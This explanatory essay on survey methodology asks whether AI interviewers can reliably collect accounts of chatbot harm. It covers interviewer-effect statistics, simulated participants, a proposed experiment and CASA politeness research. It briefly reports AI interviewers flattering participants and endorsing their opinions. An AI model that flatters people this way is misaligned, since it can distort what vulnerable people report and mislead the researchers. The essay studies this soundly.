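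InterviewBot also asked several questions at once, despite an instruction to ask one at a time. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 66 (28.7%) contained two or more. Participants often answered only the first. Suppose an interviewer asks Brooks, "When did you begin to doubt the theory, and did you tell anyone?" If he gives only a date, the researcher can't tell whether he told nobody or forgot the second question. Geiecke and Jaravel give their interviewer the same instruction and also report that language models struggle to follow it consistently.

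The figure for probes is a little too low, because the coders labelled a turn with several questions as "stacked" even if one of the questions was a probe. Zhang and colleagues resolved disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often the coders agreed independently. They treat the shortage of probes as a general pattern rather than a precise measurement. InterviewBot also sometimes interrupted people or left long pauses, and it ended one interview while the participant was still engaged.

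The bot often expressed approval too. Some of this was ordinary encouragement, such as "Those are great examples." But when a student suggested that companies might use AI to generate data and train new employees, the bot replied that it "could definitely speed up learning processes", endorsing an opinion it was supposed to be asking about. The AI interviewer in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2025) similarly told a participant that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". Such approval seems harmless in a conversation about jobs, but in an interview about harm it could influence an account that the participant is still working out.

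Five of the 15 participants said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel watched or judged. A researcher was on the video call, so they did not have real privacy, but not seeing a listener may have helped. One participant who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot never seemed confused, whereas human listeners sometimes do.

Some participants also made less effort. One "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers". Zhang and colleagues think both effects have the same cause, since a listener who can make people feel judged can also make them feel they owe a proper explanation. That's plausible, but InterviewBot hardly ever asked for more detail, so participants may have given shallow answers because nothing prompted them to go deeper. If so, more follow-up questions would help.

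The study can't show whether a human would have done better, because it had no comparable human-led interviews. A human researcher spoke with each participant after the bot did, but for a different purpose and about the bot itself. Participants' median answer was about the same length in both conversations (18.4 words with the bot and 18.6 with the researcher), but the questions were so different that this comparison is not very informative. The researcher had also helped build the bot, so participants may have held back some criticism of it.

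Participants also drew conclusions about whoever had chosen to use a bot. One said an AI interview suggested that a company "didn't have time to sit down". They were thinking of job interviews, which the researchers had not mentioned, and Zhang and colleagues consider the inference unfair to research. Someone harmed by a chatbot might well draw it anyway, because the people who want to hear their serious complaint about an AI are using another AI to ask about it.

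A survey in Brazil gives a rough idea of how many people would prefer a human interviewer. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, analysed submissions from 66 software professionals and students who had been interviewed by a customised ChatGPT. Half discussed rewriting old code, and half discussed using generative AI to manage software projects. Sixty felt comfortable with the AI interviewer. Asked to compare it with a human, 25 leaned towards the human, 13 leaned towards the AI and 28 chose the midpoint. The sample includes only people who finished the interview and sent in the results, so those who disliked the method most may be missing.

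Gheyi and colleagues did not test whether the AI interviews were as good as human ones. Doing so would have been hard, because participants sent them a summary written by ChatGPT instead of the full conversation. This would be a poor arrangement for studying AI harm, because a researcher could not tell whether ChatGPT had softened a participant's complaint.

InterviewBot asked too few probes, whereas Guven's system may have asked too many, probably because of how they were designed. In Guven's system, the researchers set a number of probes for each question, and the model often used them all. InterviewBot let the model decide how many to ask. Changing the model can matter just as much. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that the researchers tried switching to GPT-5 shortly before their study began, but it asked too many probing questions and let interviews run far too long. They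 went back to GPT-4o, for which they had already tested their prompts. A result for one AI interviewer therefore may not hold for another, or even for the same one after an update.

### Interviews and web forms

The realistic alternative to an AI interviewer is often a form. The Human Line Project used one to collect its reports of delusions, and a support group is unlikely to have the staff to interview everyone who writes in. AI interviewers have a clearer advantage over forms than over human interviewers, and the studies comparing them with forms are much larger.

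In December 2024, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to one of five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. Their paper, *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, is a preliminary draft. In one version, people chose an answer from a list and then answered a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" In another, people chose from the same list and an AI interviewer then asked follow-up questions, with instructions to ask no more than three per topic. In the other three versions, people talked to the AI interviewer before seeing the list, talked only to the AI interviewer, or chose answers without explaining them.

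People who talked to the AI interviewer wrote more than twice as much as people who got the fixed question, with 70 more words about immigration and 57 more about tariffs. They also gave more reasons for their views, on average 0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The number of reasons is better evidence than the word counts, because someone can write twice as much without adding anything. Austin and colleagues used a language model to identify the reasons. When they checked a sample of 300 labels, they found four clearly wrong and 16 doubtful.

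Judging by the hourly pay that Austin and colleagues report, the survey took about 12 minutes with AI follow-ups and 9 with the fixed question. Satisfaction was at most very slightly lower in the groups that talked to the AI. One of the researchers works for CloudResearch, which makes the interviewing platform, but the team registered its research questions in advance.

The comparison slightly favors the AI interviewers, though, because people in the AI groups had to answer more questions. A form could also include "Can you give an example?" or "Is there anything else?" without any AI. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues that compared an AI interviewer with one that asked everyone the same follow-up questions. People were more satisfied with the AI interviewer, but their answers were no richer on various measures. If that result holds up, much of the benefit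 comes from simply asking follow-up questions, and a group that can't run an AI interviewer could get some of it by adding a few to its form.

Tailored questions still seem likely to help when asking people about harm, because the cases vary. If someone writes "I stopped sleeping", a fixed prompt such as "Tell us more" doesn't make clear whether the researcher wants to hear about the sleep, the chatbot or the consequences at work. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

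Geiecke and Jaravel found a larger gain in their own study. In the interviews about meaning in life, people wrote 142% more words than a randomly chosen group who answered in open text boxes. Participants were also more confident in their answers after the interview, and sociologists who read both kinds of response thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views.

However, more people may give up on an interview than on a form. The 2026 *AI Conversational Interviewing* randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI interviewer by text, by voice or by whichever they preferred. The analysis included only 571 of them. The team couldn't match the records of about a quarter, because participants had to copy an ID number by hand. Others didn't finish, especially those who had to use voice. When participants could choose, they overwhelmingly chose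 text.

Everyone who finished the interview then filled in a standard survey on the same subject. They rated the interview as more engaging, and a large majority felt that it captured their views much better. Yet many said they would prefer the standard survey next time, particularly those who had typed. Fatigue is a likely reason, since typed answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange, much more than spoken ones did. A full account of several weeks with a chatbot could easily take more than ten exchanges, so it might be better to ask about the most important events first or split the interview into two sessions. People may tire less quickly, though, when talking about their own lives than about migration policy.

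### Why more text isn't necessarily a better account

Researchers often count words or characters because it's easy and requires no judgement, but the total depends heavily on how many questions the interviewer asks. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, the AI interviewer got about 2.2 times as many answers as the human interviewers did, and each was about 0.75 times as long, which produced 65% more text overall. The whole gain came from asking more questions, and the researchers had limited the AI interviewer to 44 per interview. Seven of its 20 interviews reached that limit. A lower limit would have reduced its lead even if its questions were just as good.

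The length of each answer isn't a reliable guide either, because a participant can tell the same story in two long answers or six short ones. Typed answers also get shorter as people tire, so an interviewer that asks 31 questions may get shorter answers on average than one that asks 14, whether the interviewer is a person or an AI.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reported that voice interviews averaged 609 words and text interviews 300. The typed sentences were longer and denser, and the researchers thought that typing led to deeper elaboration. If a study compared spoken AI interviews with typed human ones by length, the AI interviews would have an advantage because they were spoken.

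A long answer may also contain little about harm. Guven and colleagues say of interviews in general that a long answer may just be wordy and that a brief phrase can mean a great deal.

Almost every answer in Guven's study got the top score for relevance, which shows that people stayed on topic with both AI and human interviewers. But relevance scores don't distinguish between good interviews and mediocre ones.

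Specificity is a better measure, because a vague account is hard to use. But coders scored each question and answer separately, so they could miss how an answer built on earlier ones. Three partial answers could each get a middling score even if together they gave a clear picture of what happened.

Checking whether an account of AI harm contains the information the researcher needs would make more sense than measuring its length. That information might include when the problem began, what the system did, how firmly the person believed it and what happened to them afterwards. Morrin and colleagues often lacked this kind of information when they read the Human Line Project's reports.

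A complete account can still be wrong, and none of these measures would reveal that. Asking for more detail can make accounts less accurate if participants feel they should have an answer. Someone who can't remember which week they first contacted the authorities may guess after the third probe, and a coder would score that guess as more specific than "I don't remember".

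## How can an AI interviewer's effect on answers be measured?

Survey researchers usually measure interviewer effects by comparing interviewers, which isn't possible when a single model conducts every interview. To learn how an AI interviewer changes accounts of harm, a researcher has to randomly assign some participants to a different interviewer and check at least some of the answers against other evidence.

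### Comparing interviewers with one another

Suppose 20 people each interview 50 randomly assigned participants and ask whether a chatbot has ever harmed them. Each interviewer should get roughly the same share of yes answers. If the shares differ by more than chance can explain, the interviewers are affecting the answers. For example, one may sound impatient, while another keeps probing until the participant mentions a harm.

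A simple statistical model treats each answer as the sum of three parts: the average over all interviewers, the interviewer's own bias, and everything else that makes participants differ. The biases have variance τ², and the remaining differences have variance σ². The *intra-interviewer correlation*, ρ, is the interviewers' share of the total:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Even a small ρ matters if each interviewer conducts many interviews, since the same bias then enters many answers. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the variance of a survey's average. For *m* interviews per interviewer, the formula is:

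design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

*The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects, gives 35 interviews per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03 as typical values. The design effect is then 1 + 34 × 0.03 = 2.02, so a survey of 1,000 people is about as precise as one of 500 with no interviewer effect.

Yu and Elliott (2024), in *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys*, report that ρ has ranged from 0.005 to 0.102 in face-to-face surveys and from 0.0018 to 0.0184 in telephone surveys run from a central office, where supervisors watch interviewers more closely. They add that sensitive, ambiguous and open-ended questions are generally more vulnerable to interviewer effects. An interview about AI harm consists largely of such questions, so values near the top of these ranges seem more likely than those near the bottom.

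Researchers often ignore interviewer effects. More than 1,000 papers have used data from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large annual telephone survey of Americans' health. According to *The anchoring method*, Elliott and West found no evidence that any substantial proportion of these papers had accounted for interviewer effects, even though these effects multiplied the variance of some state-level estimates by ten or more.

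The method depends on assigning participants to interviewers at random. In a survey in Jordan that Yu and Elliott analysed, the share of men among each interviewer's participants varied much more in face-to-face interviews (a standard deviation of 29 percentage points) than in telephone interviews (4 points). Interviewers don't affect a participant's sex, so the face-to-face interviewers must have met different kinds of people, which probably explains some of the variation in their results. Random assignment is easier with AI interviewers, because software can pick one at random when the participant opens the link.

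### Why this fails with a single model

If one model conducts every interview, its bias is the same for everybody and shifts the average. Suppose the model's manner makes people 2 percentage points more likely to report a harm. The answers will look exactly like those from a population in which the harm is 2 points more common, and no analysis of their spread can tell the two apart. Conducting more interviews averages out the small differences in how the model words its questions, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

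The survey in Jordan shows that the spread between interviewers can fail to reveal a large shift in answers. Researchers there randomly assigned people to face-to-face or telephone interviews. Trust in the government was 36% face to face and 53% by telephone, yet the spread between interviewers differed significantly between the two modes on only one of 12 questions. Comparing the 13 telephone interviewers with each other would not have revealed the gap in trust.

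An example with assumed numbers shows what this does to precision. For *n* interviews by *k* interviewers with equal workloads, the error variance of the average is:

σ²/*n* + τ²/*k*

More interviews shrink only the first term. Suppose that about 10% of people answer yes, which gives σ² = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and that interviewers' biases have a standard deviation τ of 0.02, or 2 points. This implies a ρ of about 0.004, which is low even for telephone surveys. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, comes out as follows:

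| Interviewers | Interviews | Error from sampling people (points) | Error from interviewers (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 1 model | 1,000 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| 1 model | 80,000 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 models | 80,000 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

With one model, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 80,000 interviews reduces the standard error only from 2.21 to 2.00 points. The 80,000 interviews are about as informative as 225 interviews each conducted by a different interviewer. A researcher who used the ordinary formula would report a margin of error of 0.2 points, when the real one is nearly 4 points.

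Zins and Burgard, in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, warn that survey planners may pay for more interviews when they should use more interviewers or measure more accurately. Planners are probably more tempted to do this with AI interviewers, because an extra interview costs almost nothing.

The example assumes that the model's bias comes from the same distribution as the human interviewers' biases, but there's no good reason to think this is exactly right. If the model's bias were only about 1 point, 80,000 interviews by the model would be as accurate as 1,000 by the 20 people. The formula also leaves out any bias that all human interviewers share. If people are reluctant to confess to another person, averaging over 20 interviewers doesn't remove that bias, and a model could be closer to the truth on embarrassing questions. The example gives researchers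 a reason to measure the model's bias, but it doesn't show that human interviewers are better.

### Experiments that can find the effect

The most direct experiment randomly assigns participants to a human or an AI interviewer and uses the same interview guide and channel for both groups. Both kinds of interview should run over the same period, so that a news story about chatbots can't affect just one group. The analysis should include everyone assigned, even those who quit.

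Such an experiment needs a fair number of human interviewers. With only two, as in the study by Guven and colleagues, a difference between the groups may come from those two people's habits. If τ, the standard deviation of interviewers' effects on answers, is 2 points, the average for two human interviewers has an error of about 1.4 points however many interviews they conduct.

When comparing interviewers, it's easy to change more than one thing by accident. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), the text and voice interviewers ran on different OpenAI models, and only the voice system let participants and interviewer interrupt each other. The researchers therefore describe their results as comparisons of two whole systems rather than of typing and speaking.

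To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of knowing who asks them, a researcher can cross what participants hear about the interviewer with who really asks the questions, as Gratch and colleagues did. This gives four groups:

| | A person asks | An AI asks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants hear "a person" | True | False |
| Participants hear "an AI" | False | True |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the label, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the interviewer's behaviour. Labels can matter quite a lot. *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?* (Cuevas Villalba, 2024) describes a study in which 399 people each talked to one of three chatbots about aligning AI with human values. The exit survey called each chatbot an "AI interviewer". Several people who had talked to the simplest chatbot, which asked only prewritten questions, were frustrated that it didn't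 seem intelligent. Cuevas Villalba thinks the label raised their expectations. This is plausible, but every group saw the same label, so the study can't separate its effect from dislike of a worse chatbot. The label also appeared only after the conversation, so it could have affected people's ratings of the chatbot but not their answers to its questions.

Two of the four groups hear something false, which seems a bad way to treat someone like Brooks, though it may be acceptable in a study of shopping habits. The researcher can instead be honest and tell some participants that their interviewer may be a person or an AI and that they will find out which at the end. Participants then have the same expectations whichever interviewer they get, so any difference in their answers comes from how the interviewer behaves. Participants will guess, so the researcher should ask them afterwards what they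 guessed. This design can't show what people would say if they firmly believed something false, but few researchers studying harm need to know that.

A researcher can also vary the AI interviewer's model, developer, persona or prompt. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) recommend testing whether AI systems are robust to changes in the prompt or model, and whether they give consistent results under repeated conditions. A biased interviewer may be biased in the same way every time, so a system can easily pass the second test and fail the first. Tirumala and colleagues point out that voice software can use a different voice for each call, which might act like changing the human interviewer, though they knew of no experiment that had tried it.

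A researcher with several AI interviewers can estimate τ in the classical way, but not very precisely. With four interviewers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about half the estimate to nearly four times the estimate, even if each conducts thousands of interviews. With eight, the range narrows to between two-thirds and twice the estimate. These ranges assume that the interviewers' biases follow a bell curve and are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on much the same text. If every model is too agreeable, a researcher won't discover that by comparing them with one another.

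### Checking what people say against other evidence

Random assignment can show that two interviewers get different answers, but not which answers are closer to the truth. In an experiment in Jordan, people gave harsher opinions face to face than on the telephone. Yu and Elliott suggest that the harsher opinions may have been more honest, because the government is authoritarian. The experiment can't confirm this, and one might expect people to be franker on the telephone, with nobody in the room.

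One possible check is a *list experiment*, also known as the item count technique. A random half of participants see four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have been in love with a chatbot". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of people have been in love with a chatbot, although no individual has admitted it. The researcher can then compare this figure with the percentages who say they have when a human or an AI asks them directly.

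This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1 and each half of the sample contains 1,000 people, the estimate has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people, with 10% answering yes, would have a standard error of 0.7 points. List experiments therefore suit fairly common experiences among users of companion chatbots, but not rare harms.

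When records such as chat logs exist, they are more useful. If a participant says the chatbot told them to stop taking their medication, the log can show whether it did. Researchers can then compare how often accounts match the logs under each kind of interviewer. Participants should decide whether to share their logs before they learn who will interview them. Otherwise, a likeable interviewer may persuade more people to share, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

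### Showing that two interviewers are equivalent

Researchers can use *equivalence testing* to show that an AI interviewer makes no important difference. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small study will usually fail to find one. The researcher decides in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely inside the margin. The specificity result from Guven's experiment would have failed this test with a margin of half a point.

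This takes a lot of interviews when a harm is rare. Suppose 2% of chatbot users would report a certain harm, and the researcher wants to show that human and AI interviewers get rates within 1 point of each other. The number of interviews needed in each group is approximately:

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 1.282)² / *margin*²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, and the 1.282 gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the two interviewers really are equal. With *p* = 0.02 and a margin of 0.01, each group needs about 3,360 interviews. If each human interviewer conducts 50 interviews and ρ is 0.01, the design effect of 1.49 raises the human group to about 5,000 interviews, which would take 100 interviewers. This margin is still loose, because one interviewer could find the harm in 1.5% of users and the other in 2.4%, and the difference would fall within it. Halving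 the margin would quadruple the number of interviews needed.

It makes more sense to recruit people who already say that an AI harmed them, and to compare what they disclose about it. Most of the things worth measuring are common among these people, so a few hundred interviews per comparison group may be enough. However, the results would be of little use for estimating how many people would report a harm in the first place.

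### Simulated participants

Researchers can test a new AI interviewer on simulated participants, which are language models playing interviewees, before using it with people. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more thoroughly than most in *InterviewPlayground*. Their software gives each simulated participant a short biography and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, including memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. A language model also writes 200 memories for each participant, six of them relevant to the study. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five memories that best match it, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and the model writes an answer.

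The team checked the simulation in two ways. First, three experts in qualitative research rated 100 interview excerpts, half of them from real participants. The simulated participants averaged 3.51 out of 4 for realism and the real ones 3.34, a difference that was not statistically significant. Second, the team ran 15 studies with 450 people, using five AI interviewers on three topics: obesity, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. They then ran the same 15 combinations with simulated participants and compared the results on 12 measures. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean the simulations predicted perfectly which studies would score higher.

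That average is somewhat inflated by five measures of the interviewer's own behaviour, such as how many leading questions it asks. Their correlations average 0.94, presumably because an interviewer behaves much the same way with everyone. The correlation was only 0.67 for participants' overall experience and 0.60 for their comfort (95% interval 0.13 to 0.85). The same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the participants and scored most of the measures. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers not to rely solely on language models to evaluate work done by language models, and this study's results with human participants support that advice.

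In the transcripts with the lowest comfort ratings, Ivey and colleagues found that simulated participants stated their discomfort openly, with remarks such as "I don't really want to get into it". Real people tended not to mention it in the interview, and instead pressed a button to report the question or left a note in the survey afterwards. As a result, the AI interviewer would drop a subject when a simulated participant objected but keep probing a real person who hadn't. A team that tested its interviewer only on simulated participants could wrongly conclude that it backs off when real people are upset.

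Ivey and colleagues also left hostility and mental impairment out of the simulation because they are complex, rare and high-stakes, though both could easily come up in interviews about AI harm. Simulated participants cannot show whether people disclose more to a machine, because the researcher sets their willingness to disclose in advance. They are still good for finding crude faults before Brooks does. Repetitive questioning was the most common cause of bad experiences in both kinds of interview, and one real participant complained of getting the same question for the sixth time.

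Staff can also look for faults by playing difficult respondents. For *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), assistants and researchers talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview, and the team used the results to improve the prompts.

### A study of AI harms

The following design would test whether people who say a chatbot harmed them hold back more with an AI interviewer than with a human one. It needs 1,200 participants and does not involve deceiving them.

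1. **Pilot.** The team tests every AI interviewer on simulated participants, then on staff playing distressed or silent people, and then on a few volunteers whose difficulties are over. Participants get a button like the one Ivey and colleagues used, which tells the interviewer to change the subject and alerts the researchers.
2. **Recruitment.** Participants come from support groups and from general survey panels, since people in support groups have often told their story before. They say which chatbot harmed them and whether they will share their chat logs. Only then does the software assign an interviewer.
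3. **Interviewers.** Thirty people interview 20 participants each, and AI interviewers take the other 600, all in the same chat window. Half of the AI group get a model made by the company they are complaining about, and half get another company's model. One model can fill both roles: Google's would be the same-company interviewer for someone harmed by Gemini and the other-company interviewer for someone harmed by ChatGPT. Half of each AI group get a warm prompt and half a neutral one.
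4. **Hosting.** The models run on the university's own machines, for privacy and to keep the model versions constant. The cost is that the study can cover only companies that release models for others to run.
5. **Information.** Half of the participants learn at the start whether their interviewer is a person or an AI and, if it's an AI, who made it. The others hear that it could be either. The software delays the AI's questions to match human typing, because otherwise the speed would give it away.
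6. **Main outcome.** Afterwards, everyone fills in a private form listing sensitive experiences, such as thoughts of self-harm, romantic attachment, lost money and lying to family. They mark which ones happened and which they kept from the interviewer. The outcome is the share who held something back, counting anyone who quit. People can conceal things on a form too, so human coders also check the transcripts, with the interviewer's turns removed to make it harder to guess who was asking, and compare accounts with any logs.
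7. **Analysis.** The team registers its plan in advance and tests whether the human and AI groups are within 10 points of each other. If about half of people hold something back, this takes roughly 430 interviews per group. With 20 interviews per person and a ρ of 0.02, the human side needs about 590.

The other comparisons would be less precise. Researchers could reliably detect an effect of knowing who is asking, or of knowing that the AI comes from the company concerned, only if it were at least about 16 points. A smaller effect could still matter, so if they find no clear difference, they should report the interval around their estimate.

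Thirty trained interviewers are expensive, and many teams won't have them. Von Sanden and Steel show that survey organisations can save money by estimating interviewer effects from a sample of their interviewers instead of redesigning the whole survey. A team that already runs thousands of AI interviews should be able to do something similar by sending a few hundred randomly chosen participants to human interviewers and a few hundred more to other models, leaving the rest of its study unchanged.

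## Do people soften criticism of AI when an AI is asking?

People might soften their criticism, but the evidence is old and hasn't replicated well. In the 1990s, students rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. The closest replication used a much larger sample and found no difference. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current language model. Some people also resent being questioned by an AI, so an AI interviewer could just as well make their accounts of AI harm harsher, or discourage them from giving any.

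### Rating a computer to its face

People tend to be polite when someone asks about himself. Reeves and Nass (1996) use their own book as an example. If one of them phoned to ask how you liked it, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be more critical if someone else called. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are also polite to a computer that asks about itself. They ran two studies with 30 participants each, one using a text-based computer and the other a computer with a voice.

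Heyselaar (2023) later repeated the text version and described the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The original participants, Stanford undergraduates, each took a short lesson on American culture at a computer, which displayed 20 facts, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After a 12-question test, the computer told every student that 8 answers were correct, whatever they had written, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The praise was meant to make the polite answer obvious.

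The students then rated the lesson and the scoring on 21 items, using adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the teaching computer and 4.5 on the other one, on a scale of roughly ten points. Nass and colleagues report that ratings on paper were also lower than those on the teaching computer, and that the voice study gave the same pattern.

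Ratings on the same computer also varied less from student to student (an average standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 2.5). Nass's team took this as another sign of politeness, reasoning that honest opinions differ more than polite ones. But their test treated the 21 items as independent evidence even though the same few students had rated all of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

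The difference in average ratings was very large, with a *d* of about 1.6, nearly five times the average effect that Weisband and Kiesler found for disclosure on computers. With ten people in each group, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance, so a significant result is likely to be an overestimate.

The study also differs from an interview about harm. The computer had taught the students trivia and hadn't hurt anyone, and the students rated it with adjectives instead of describing events. If people soften their criticism, they probably soften judgements more than facts. Brooks might politely call ChatGPT "helpful in some ways" and still report accurately that it told him to warn the authorities.

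### Why anyone would be polite to a machine

Nass and his collaborators explained the result with a theory called *computers are social actors*, or CASA. According to the theory, people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that computers have feelings. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved when only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved in richly social ways, so people respond out of habit when a machine gives a social cue such as praise.

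This is different from *anthropomorphism*, the conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. If the theory is right, someone can insist that a chatbot is only software and still soften criticism as if it had feelings to hurt. The theory also implies that experience with computers shouldn't matter much. Reeves and Nass claimed that every group they had tested responded this way, and thirty years is far too short for brains to evolve.

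Other researchers accept a weaker version of this claim, that people may be somewhat polite to a computer but less polite than they would be to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told participants that their interviewer was either a human or a computer, and found that people did more to engage or appease the "human". Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, which used structured text conversations, also challenged the idea that people treat humans and computers alike. In research on AI harm, a human interviewer who works for the AI company could therefore get softer answers than the company's chatbot.

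A more recent revision of the theory drops the idea that people simply apply their habits with other people to machines. As *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises it, people who use social technology for long enough may develop separate scripts for dealing with machines. Frequent chatbot users regularly tell chatbots they're wrong, and might have learned that nothing bad happens when they do.

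### What happened when others tried it

Heyselaar's replication is the best test of the original finding. She followed the published scripts with 132 people at a Dutch university, using only the same-computer and different-computer conditions. Average ratings were 5.7 in both (*d* = −0.03), and the spread didn't differ either. Her sample was easily large enough to detect an effect as large as the original, though she could have missed an effect of about *d* = 0.3.

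Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is still new. In the early 1990s, even students who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and emails on them, so a computer that taught and praised was a novelty. She also uses novelty to explain the mixed results of other studies. Carolus and colleagues, for example, found a social response to smartphones, while Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger found none in web and automated telephone surveys in 2003. The survey result matters more here because it comes from interviewing. Tourangeau (2001) had earlier discussed whether a computer interface might trigger social desirability effects much as a person does.

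Novelty is a flexible explanation, since it's easy to decide after the fact that a technology had stopped being new. Heyselaar also mentions that people now expect computers to share data over the internet, so her participants may have assumed that the first computer would receive what they entered on the second, and been polite in both rooms. Her averages fit this explanation well, because both groups gave ratings close to those of the *polite* group in the original study. But ratings by Dutch students in 2022 and American students in the 1990s could match for many other reasons.

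Age may be part of the answer. The average age of Heyselaar's participants was 22.7. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still respond to computers socially, but that adults aged 18 to 29 show no effect. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults a simulated language model. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, treated it as the least human-like. If these results hold up, experiments on students could miss politeness among older users, and an AI interviewer could make a harm look more common among young people only because they complain more freely.

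Research on robots mostly counts against the theory. Leichtmann and Nitsch tested the politeness effect with a robot in 2020, and their data didn't support it. *One size fits all?* adapted a psychological measure of small kindnesses for use with robots, and people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people.

The results for chatbots support the theory more, but they don't concern criticism. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 experiment and found that a conversational, human-like style still made people feel more strongly that somebody was there, although the effects were generally smaller than before. TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT* describes a December 2024 poll by the site's owner, Future, in which 71% of British and 67% of American respondents said they were polite to AI. But typing "please" takes almost no effort, and a person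 who does it can still give the chatbot a low rating.

### The same model, a sibling or a stranger

An AI interviewer can run on the same model that the person is complaining about, a different model from the same company, or another company's AI. Researchers need to distinguish these cases because the theories make different predictions about them.

The politeness experiment is hard to apply when the interviewer is the same model that people are criticizing. Students gave lower ratings when they moved to a "different" computer, even though it was physically identical to the one that had taught them. By that standard, a fresh copy of ChatGPT might count as a different computer. People would soften their criticism only if they saw the interviewer as the same individual, perhaps because it had the same name and voice or remembered their earlier conversations. Someone who thinks of "my ChatGPT"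 as one friend might soften their criticism in any chat window, while someone who thinks of it as software on a server might not do so even in the original chat.

Participants' beliefs about the interviewer also matter more than which model it runs on. If a university puts its own logo on an interviewer built with an OpenAI model, participants may never learn that it is related to ChatGPT, and then they have no reason to soften their criticism of ChatGPT.

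Takeuchi and Katagiri (1998), in *Reciprocity in Human-Computer Interaction and its Cultural Dependency*, came closest to testing all three relations. After a computer had helped them, Japanese participants were asked to do a favour in return for the same computer, a new one from the same group, or a new one from a different group. How they returned the favour depended on the group. In similar research where brand marked the group, Japanese participants returned the favour to a second computer of the same brand but not to one of another brand. If this carries over to criticism, harmed users might also soften their criticism when interviewed by a sibling of the model that harmed them. But returning a favour isn't the same as holding back a complaint, and Takeuchi and Katagiri found considerable differences between Japanese and American participants in some conditions.

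Users may also be judging the company rather than the model. According to the encyclopedia entry *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people using cloud services judged the service provider more than the machine in front of them. If people think of chatbots, which also run in the cloud, in the same way, their answers will depend on how they feel about the company, and it shouldn't matter which of its models asks the questions.

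The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with the same questions on an independent web form:

| Explanation | Same model | Sibling from the same company | Another company's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness to an individual machine | Softer, if people see it as the same individual | No change | No change |
| Loyalty to a company's products | Softer | Softer | No change |
| Loyalty to AI in general | Softer | Softer | Softer |
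| Feelings about the company | Softer or harsher | Softer or harsher | No change |
| Politeness has worn off | No change | No change | No change |
| Retaliation | Harsher | Harsher, if people blame the company | Harsher, if people blame AI in general |

An experiment with only two interviewers can't distinguish between these explanations. If people criticize a model more softly when that model interviews them than when a rival company's model does, they could be showing politeness to an individual or loyalty to a company. Adding a sibling model from the same company would separate the two. The web form is also needed because people who are loyal to all AI would give equally soft answers to every AI interviewer, so comparing only those interviewers wouldn't reveal the softening.

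### Who runs the study

The sponsor effect is separate, because the organisation running a study doesn't have to be the company that made the interviewer. A university can use OpenAI's model to ask about ChatGPT, and OpenAI could in principle hire people to do the same interviews.

A study's sponsor can affect the results by changing who takes part, even if nobody changes their answers. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have had a harmful experience, and that everyone who is interviewed answers honestly. If a university invites all the users, and 20% of both the harmed and the unharmed accept, the interviews will show the correct harm rate of 10%. Now suppose the company sends the invitation instead, and 30% of the unharmed users accept but only 15% of the harmed ones, who have lost trust in it. Then 15 of the 285 participants, or about 5%, will report harm. If 45% of the harmed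 users accept because they are keen to complain, the figure will be about 14%.

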